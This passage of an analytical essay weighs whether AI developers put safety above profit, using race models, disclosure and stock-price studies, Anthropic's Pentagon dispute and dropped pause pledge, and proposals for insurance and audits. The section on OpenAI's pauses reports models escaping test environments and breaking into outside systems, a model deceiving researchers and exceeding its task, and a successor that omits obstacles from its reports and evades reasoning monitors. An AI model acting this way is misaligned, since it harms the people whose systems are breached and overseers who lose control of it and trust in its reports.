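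The race is a prisoner's dilemma if *q* is below this level and a stag hunt if it is above. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together. Each wants to do so if he trusts the other to stay, but would rather chase rabbits than wait for the stag alone. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates they should want to pause if they could be sure that everyone else would.

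Where the switch happens doesn't depend on how terrible it would be to lose the race. The prospect of losing gives each side a reason to build if the other is building, but not if the other has stopped.

The argument is convincing about people who would count a catastrophe as a loss many times greater than any prize, but a company can lose only what it has. Suppose winning would add $540 billion to the value of the $60 billion developer. The switch then happens at a catastrophe risk of 540/(540 + 60), or 90 per cent. At any lower risk, a company that cared only about its own value would build even if all its rivals had stopped. So the same race can be a stag hunt for a chief executive who thinks about his family and a prisoner's dilemma for his company.

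In both the essay and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm should race if it expects the others to. They differ partly because the firms have different choices. In the essay, each side either builds or doesn't, and the risk is the same whoever builds. In the model, the firms decide how careful to be, so the risk depends on how hard they compete. A firm without competitors could go slowly, and AGI might then be worth building after all. The essay also has only two sides. An agreement among ten developers is more fragile, because any of them may abandon it if it suspects that one of the other nine will.

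A third set of payoffs fits neither description. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player chooses in every round to develop safely or unsafely. Two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Leaving risk aside, both players do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe, which would not be true in a prisoner's dilemma. But the risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of not losing everything. Safety is better for both once the chance of losing everything exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. Below that, both do better if both are always unsafe, and only outsiders would have reason to object.

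Studies of races between countries have found similar turning points. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding existential risks could make cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes conditions in which two states would both prefer to pause but would first have to trust each other. These results apply only partly to companies, because a government answers for citizens who would die in the catastrophe, while a company's losses stop at bankruptcy.

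### Firms that watch each other

The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model decide only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, criticize such models for this and let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, which is less than a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when at least one firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. It may then happen at any time, and would end both firms' profits for good.

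A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at top speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival does. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but without risk. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and suppose for simplicity that racing brings a constant disaster rate λ. For each dollar of current annual profit, a firm is then worth

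1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Both firms prefer pacing if the disaster rate, λ, is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). Suppose that racing would make profits grow by 20 per cent a year, that *g* is one half and that *r* is 25 per cent. The firms then prefer pacing when the disaster rate is above 10 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, pacing is worth 6.7 times current profits and racing is worth 5 times.

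Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. When the danger is moderate, either pattern can persist, because each firm will race if it expects the other to race. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain themselves without government help. A firm is more willing to hold back if it is more patient or expects safety knowledge to improve quickly.

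This is the best theoretical case for relying on developers' self-interest in a race. It applies only to disasters that would put the developers out of business, and a danger that counts as low in this argument may look very high to everyone else. With the numbers above, both firms would prefer to race if the disaster rate were 5 per cent a year, a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years.

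The firms also have to be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm can keep its latest capabilities secret for a time. The longer the secret lasts, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to stop pacing. A developer that uses its best models internally for months before releasing them could build a lead this way.

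In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster rival developers go than they would like to. He considers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He estimates that three competing developers would get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. This calculation leaves out the public's losses, so even purely selfish developers would want to go much more slowly if they could do it together.

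Gan separates the two causes that appeared in the example of the three-month delay. Each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger it adds for the group, and each wants to take the prize from the others. In his main calculation, the contest for the prize matters more. Removing it first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk. Its share is smaller if he removes the other cause first, and averages 65 per cent over the two orders. If he assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average falls to 44 per cent.

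These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose the speed he had assumed. His calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for real developers to race this hard, not whether they do.

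### When a good name is no protection

Two egoists who deal with each other repeatedly can restrain each other if both value the future enough, and a developer that wants customers to come back is in a similar position. Rare disasters weaken this restraint because customers can't learn from them in time. Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and another has a 2 per cent chance. A customer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a given developer is the safer one. After five years without a disaster from that developer, she should raise her estimate only to 0.951/(0.951 + 0.904), or 51 per cent. If 1 and 2 per cent were instead the rates at which the developers' models failed at ordinary jobs, a thousand jobs from each would produce about ten failures from one and twenty from the other, and she would know which to buy from.

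After a disaster, customers can still punish a developer for its damaged reputation, but as with a lawsuit, the developer can't lose more than it has.

Hidden faults don't damage a developer's reputation, and often only the developer is in a position to find them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the companies best placed to understand the risks of models in use have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. Concern for reputation can then work against safety by discouraging developers from looking for faults, since publishing them brings bad press and a developer that never looks can truthfully say it knows of none.

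Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five large AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and invented facts. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with these subjects. Since the universities had no products to protect, commercial motives probably explain only part of the neglect. Some of the rest may be because academics find it hard to study these subjects without the companies' data. The count excludes the companies' unpublished research.

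A developer would have even less reason to protect its reputation if it expected to win a lead so large that it no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Suppose a developer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is patient enough to value the next round at 90 per cent of the present one, but thinks there is an even chance that somebody will win outright before then. It then values the next round at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of the present one, which is less than the 50 per cent that cooperation requires, so it does better by cheating.

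This inference comes from the game, not from observing any developer. It is uncertain whether anyone could win such a lead, and a company that came first for only a year would still need customers afterwards. But it may be enough that executives believe it is possible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that industry leaders describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms.

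### Which harms companies report to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings give some idea of which harms they expect to cost them money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with recorded AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used a language model to sort both into 24 types of risk. In 1,901 cases, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

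In half of those cases, the company disclosed no risk of that type either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

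The contrast also appears within single companies, so it isn't due to some companies being more forthcoming than others. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 66 per cent of its system failures but before none of its harms to society. The contrast has also persisted over time. The share of all incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society since 2024 it was still 96 per cent.

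Fraud is a useful test because its victims are identifiable and know they have lost money. Even so, the filings left out the type of risk in 42 per cent of fraud cases, compared with 33 per cent of system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the loss rarely reaches the company, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. If so, even a harm with identifiable victims becomes the company's problem only if someone can make the company pay.

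The study can't prove that the undisclosed harms cost companies nothing, because it measures what they disclosed, not what they lost. Some may have suffered losses without disclosing them. For a company of Alphabet's size, a single incident may be too small to matter to investors, no matter who it hurts. Part of the result is also unsurprising because the legal standard is based on what matters to investors, not the public. The study also excludes private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

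### What share prices can reveal

Investors might worry about risks that companies don't report. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for signs of this in 7,787 articles about AI risk that *The Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025. She grouped the articles' recurring subjects into broad kinds of risk, measured the daily amount of news about each, and estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in that amount. If investors dislike a risk that they can't avoid by diversifying, shares exposed to it should earn higher returns on average to compensate them.

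Shen found reliable evidence of this only for misinformation, one of the four kinds of risk she could test. Shares that rose most with misinformation news earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than those that rose least, or about 6 to 7 per cent a year, after she adjusted for other common influences on returns. She found no reliable effect for privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm.

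Even the one positive result may have little to do with false information. Shen read the articles behind the largest peaks in misinformation news and found that most were about regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. She concludes that investors probably want compensation for uncertainty about AI policy. Investors can therefore care about how governments will regulate AI companies without caring much about how the companies' models affect other people.

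Shen could not test how investors regard the failure of an AI system itself, because the newspaper's coverage did not yield a usable measure of that risk. Her method would also miss a danger that threatened only one developer, because investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. A developer's shares could lose half their value in a day after an accident without ever having paid the extra return she was looking for.

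## What developers did when safety had a cost

Share prices show what investors expect, but not what a developer will do when the safe choice is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced such choices in 2026. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand and lost its military contracts, and in the same week it withdrew a pledge to pause work on dangerous models. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and shelved one it had planned to release within weeks.

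### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*. Its terms for military customers ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to Mondaq. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company that if it kept refusing to drop them, he might invoke the Defense Production Act or label it a supply-chain risk.

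Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government formally applied the label in early March, having previously reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). Military contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

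Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, in violation of the First Amendment. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

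On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the two judges had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

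### What the Pentagon could fairly say

Commanders need to know in advance that their equipment will work, because a missile crew can't stop to settle a contract dispute with the supplier. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

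Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, also objected to a private company inserting its opinions "in the chain of command". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. Someone persuaded by this can think that Anthropic acted from conscience and still did wrong.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a threat to national security. In her first ruling on the case, in March, Lin observed that the Pentagon had used Claude on the same terms for over a year and could have dealt with its concerns through ordinary contracting. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its restrictions. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks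 failed. On 20 November, Michael complained on television that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, much more than the two exceptions the company had asked for.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million contract. In its complaint of 9 March, it said "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term because private customers were having doubts too. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was claiming to have lost billions of dollars in business.

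Anthropic has good reason to describe a large injury in its lawsuit, but its prospectus for investors gives a milder impression. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue, and that the company said only that it "may" suffer material losses from the dispute. That percentage leaves out private firms that dropped Claude to protect their military work, however, and it may leave out government contracts that Anthropic had already lost.

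Hegseth's first announcement threatened Anthropic's computing power as well as its sales, because Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell to the military. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the military, Anthropic might not have been able to run its models at all. Most lawyers thought the law didn't allow such an order, and the government later conceded in court that contractors could use Claude in their other work. But when Anthropic refused, it knew the label might be coming and didn't know how far officials would try to extend it.

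Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after the refusal. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on Nasdaq, the most any company has raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. None of this proves that the refusal was profitable, because demand for AI models was growing quickly anyway and nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned if it had given in. If a company's revenue triples from $20 billion to $60 billion but would have reached $63 billion without a quarrel with the government, the quarrel cost it $3 billion.

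Anthropic may have gained something by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI seemed to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, but said other safeguards would have the same effect in practice. Many people doubted this, and OpenAI later admitted the announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Anthropic would probably have faced at least as much anger if it had accepted, because it sells itself as the careful developer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that mishandling safety could hurt the company's brand and results.

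An egoist can use these facts to explain Anthropic's refusal as self-interest. Suppose Anthropic expected that giving in would drive away customers and engineers worth $500 million. Refusing would then make business sense if Anthropic lost only the $200 million contract, but not if the label cost it $2 billion. The egoist has to assume that Anthropic expected the smaller loss or valued its reputation very highly. The egoist could add that a company that gives in to one threat will soon receive another.

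A moralist can accept Anthropic's stated reasons, which were that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The objection to surveillance doesn't depend on the size of the contract, and Anthropic maintained it after Hegseth had said what the penalty would be. The moralist's explanation is simpler here because it doesn't require guessing how much Anthropic valued its reputation. It is less helpful for the months that followed, because Anthropic had by then sued the government and become famous for its stand, so backing down would have hurt its reputation whatever its original motive.

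### The pledge to pause

Three days before Trump and Hegseth announced their bans, Anthropic dropped a different commitment. It had pledged in its 2023 safety framework to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer included this pledge. Anthropic would now consider delaying a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it no longer promised to stop if they were close behind. It promised instead to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

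Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The prospectus similarly warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt comparable safeguards, so some risks will remain whatever Anthropic does.

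This argument is respectable because a delay does the public little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Someone who judges acts by their results could support the change if they think Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place. But most developers probably think they are more careful than their rivals, and some of them must be wrong.

The argument was also available in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The company was always going to lose most by keeping a pledge to pause when those competitors were close, and people who valued the pledge presumably did so because it covered that situation. A moralist like Prichard would ask whether anything had changed except how much Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic could answer that a policy that a company publishes and revises isn't a promise to anyone in particular. That is partly true,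 though customers and employees may have relied on it.

An egoist can easily explain this change. A developer with a long lead loses little by waiting a few months, while one with a close rival might permanently lose its position. The new policy still allows for delay when the developer is well ahead but no longer requires it when a rival is close, which is how a selfish company would have written it. The old pledge could have become very awkward for a company preparing to sell shares, since investors would have had to allow for the chance that it would stop developing its main product. Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the pledge, because people now know that it may revise its remaining commitments too.

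In one week, the same executives kept one costly commitment and abandoned another. Keeping either would have cost money, so that alone can't explain the difference. Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic sales but left it free to go on building better models, whereas a long pause could have ended its position among the leading developers. An egoist will say that Anthropic gave up revenue to protect its lead. A moralist can reply that agreeing to mass surveillance would have meant taking part in a wrong, whereas by not pausing Anthropic only fails to prevent a danger that it thinks others would create anyway. Many people think the duty not to take part in a wrong is stricter than the duty to prevent a danger. The company's choices that week fit both explanations equally well.

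### OpenAI's pauses

In July, some OpenAI models evaded the restrictions on an internal evaluation, got out of their test environments, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped.

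The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not disclose this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring before it resumed training.

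During the same pause, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to work unattended for longer than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things that were not part of its task, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's requirements for staying within a task, getting permission and telling users what it had done (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*).

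Neither decision seems to have been ruinous. Eleven days is 3 per cent of a year, and OpenAI spent them on security work that it needed to do anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra might have brought in a lot of money, but OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the cancellation, so it had new products to sell. It has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime when a person does it, and a company whose agents do it can expect lawsuits and investigations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One agent, assigned to research health spending, got into an Australian government website in June and then three more government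 systems. The Australian prime minister described the incident publicly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies, including Anthropic. An agent that can escape its sandbox may also damage its developer's own systems.

An egoist can therefore explain OpenAI's conduct. Paying customers notice when a model exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and they would notice it most in a model sold for working unsupervised. Releasing the model could have cost OpenAI more than the sales were worth, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

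A moralist would say OpenAI had a duty to stop as soon as it found it couldn't contain its models, because the people whose systems the models entered had never agreed to the risk. She can accept that OpenAI did this in September, but she would also have wanted it to tell the victims quickly. Australian officials complained that they had waited almost three months to be told. That delay looks like self-protection, though part of it may be innocent, because OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' past activity only after the July break-in.

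The two explanations might have implied different times to resume. A selfish developer would resume once further delay hurt it more than the remaining danger did, and a dutiful one once the remaining danger to everybody was low enough. OpenAI's account of its repairs is consistent with both. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it communicated poorly with users. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much better than the cancelled model, but OpenAI evidently didn't treat every fault of this kind as a reason to wait.

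### Does safety always give way?

The most cynical view of these companies is that they keep safety measures only until those measures get in the way of power. People who hold this view usually grant that many employees, and perhaps the executives, sincerely want to protect the public, and that their work visibly affects the products. But they predict that whenever a safety measure would seriously slow a company down, the company will drop it and find a high-minded reason for doing so. They point to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which didn't get the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Anthropic's pledge to pause is just as good an example, because the company dropped it and gave a high-minded reason.

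The Pentagon dispute is a problem for the view that safety always gives way. On that view, Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms, either quietly or with public regret on the ground that a worse company would otherwise take the work. Instead it refused, lost the contract, received the label and remains one of the leading developers. It doesn't help the view to reply, as a cynic might, that Anthropic wanted power all along and was showing the government who was in charge. If giving in and refusing both count as seeking power, the theory can't predict which one a developer will choose.

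The narrower claim that developers will give up money for safety but not time holds up better. Researchers building more capable models resent a safety review that delays their release date, but they mind much less if a separate team uses 5 per cent of the company's computers. For a company in a race, stopping all training for 18 days (5 per cent of a year) may be much worse than lending out 5 per cent of its machines all year, although both take the same amount of computing away from training. On this account, a safety team can get a great deal done as long as it doesn't delay releases.

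A safety team's research can be useful even if it also brings the company good publicity, and a bargain can benefit both sides even when neither gives up what it values most. Some critics therefore go too far when they conclude that such teams merely protect the company's image. But they are right that such a bargain fails in the cases that matter most, when a model is nearly ready and the only safe course is to wait.

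The narrower version fits what both companies did. Anthropic gave up revenue in the Pentagon dispute but refused to bind itself to a pause, and OpenAI gave up only 11 days. But a theory is easy to fit to events that have already happened. A fairer test would be whether a developer waits six months while a close rival goes ahead. If it did so without being forced to, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

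### Whether the warnings are sincere

Executives at both companies warn that AI could be catastrophic, and in September Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together. Many commentators think these statements are a sales technique or an attempt to get the government to ban smaller competitors.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all such stories are false. He first points out that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award and now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

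Alexander's second point is that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. He can't have invented a fear in 2013 to raise the price of shares he would sell in 2026. Alexander adds that the discussion and the interview would have been remarkably stupid as corporate plots.

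Alexander is convincing about the origin of the warnings, but even if an executive sincerely believes them, his company may not act on them when doing so is expensive. Some of Alexander's own evidence on this is discouraging. He writes that at OpenAI, Amodei led a group that put safety first, while a group around the company's president, Greg Brockman, put business first and usually won their disputes. One adviser remembered presenting a plan to avoid an arms race between developers, only for Brockman to keep asking how the company could raise more money and win.

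The resignations are better evidence of good motives than anything an executive says. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. But if the employees most willing to make sacrifices keep leaving, the companies will be run by people who are less willing to make them. Kokotajlo says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that current employees still invite him to speak, and that they keep asking each other whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Mills thinks both companies have a financial incentive to move fast, because they need constantly improving models to justify their valuations.

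Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, agrees that many of the executives' views are "very genuinely held", but objects in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the executives also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent enormous sums, and cheaper models that anyone can download and run, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind. Rules that put those models at a disadvantage would help both companies whether or not the rules made anyone safer. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the call to slow down "very suspicious", though she too thinks the companies are worried about safety as well as sales.

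Alexander and von Thun disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Saying that somebody has a conflict of interest doesn't accuse him of lying. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties must hand over the case even if everyone trusts him, because neither he nor anyone else can be sure that the shares haven't affected his judgement. Likewise, an executive could have feared AI since 2013 and still overestimate the danger of his competitors' models compared with his own. Von Thun's conclusion that the companies shouldn't be allowed to form a "safety cartel" therefore follows even if Alexander is right about every executive he discusses.

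Cowen also thinks that the rival chief executives are sincere, but he allows that an executive may want wealth and fame as well as to help humanity, and may think that winning the race would achieve all three. This is more believable than pure greed or pure benevolence, and it explains why people who know the executives well can honestly vouch for them. It is also the hardest view to test. The best test would come if an executive decided that the world would be safer with a rival in the lead, but none is known to have said so.

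### Decisions that make the news

All three episodes are famous, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Each company knew that journalists, regulators and possible investors were watching or soon would be. Unlike the trustee's secret deposit, a dispute with the president of the United States is about as public as a business decision can be.

If Anthropic expected the Pentagon's label to cost it as much as it now says, then at least one developer has accepted a serious loss on principle. Published commitments don't always hold when keeping them would hurt the developer, as Anthropic's pledge to pause shows. A few cases like these can refute sweeping claims, but they can't establish how often developers choose safety, and famous cases may be very misleading.

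Suppose developers face 100 decisions a year in which safety conflicts with their interests, and they choose safety in 20. If companies publicize their safe choices, newspapers might report half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80. The public would then read about ten safe choices and eight unsafe ones, and would think developers choose safety more often than not. If leaks and accidents reveal the unsafe choices instead, newspapers might report half of the 80 and a tenth of the 20. The public would then read about 40 unsafe choices and two safe ones, and would underestimate how often developers choose safety. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these two patterns is closer to what happens.

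Better evidence would come from routine decisions that customers and journalists were unlikely to hear about, and some exists. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI systems, carried out a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. Outsiders would learn more about a developer's priorities if they could check whether it fixes such weaknesses promptly, even when that delays a release, than they would from another well-publicised pause.

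## Arrangements that bring a developer's interest closer to its duty

A developer that delays a release to fix a weakness nobody else knows about will usually lose money. Scheffler's idea of potential congruence suggests that this could change, because laws and institutions help determine how often duty and interest conflict. Kant's merchant at the crossroads gained a business reason to be honest when the town posted its prices along the road. Insurance, audits, common rules and company charters might similarly bring developers' interests closer to their duties, though each covers only some situations.

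### Insurance against catastrophe

Liability can't cost a developer more than it has. Three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This reduction was worth $10.6 billion to everyone together but only $0.6 billion to the company, because the company had only $60 billion to lose.

Suppose the law required that company to buy insurance covering the first $300 billion of victims' losses. An insurer that broke even would charge 0.02 × $300 billion = $6 billion for an untested model and $3 billion for a tested one. Testing would then save the company $3 billion in premiums as well as the original $0.6 billion, so it would wait even if the delay cost $3.5 billion. The other $700 billion of harm would still have no effect on its decision.

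Insurance rewards testing only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has done the tests. If it charged $4.5 billion either way, testing would not lower the premium. Insurance might even make the developer more careless about smaller accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, the company would pay for a $20 billion accident itself, but with it the company might pay only the first billion.

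*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards, and reject claims after gross negligence. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged customers to hide information.

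The paper concludes that insurers can do the most good by covering catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers already punish ordinary faults by leaving, so insurers can add less there. But most policies exclude catastrophes, and the paper argues that the market is unlikely to fill this gap unaided. It recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against them, which would encourage a single specialised insurer to cover the few largest developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to want those rivals inspected. The law would also stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, because that would leave the risk with the developer.

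Insurers would find it hard to price the risk of a kind of accident that has never happened. If the insurer thought the chance was 0.2 per cent without the tests and 0.1 per cent with them, testing would save the developer only $0.3 billion in premiums. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

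Insurance also depends on courts holding developers liable. Legislators who write safety rules may be tempted to shield from lawsuits any company that follows them. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei thinks a company that obeys the rules should still pay for harm it causes through carelessness. He is right, because a developer will often learn of a new danger before the regulator does. If obeying the rules were a complete defence, the developer would have no financial reason to deal with that danger until the rules covered it.

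### Letting outsiders check

In the experiment on data leaks, people avoided the AI when they couldn't tell how secure it was, so a secure developer stood to gain by proving its security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

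Internal use matters because outsiders otherwise know only what developers choose to publish about it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that each company reports on its AI-run research voluntarily and uses its own measures. They work out from Anthropic's reports that its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

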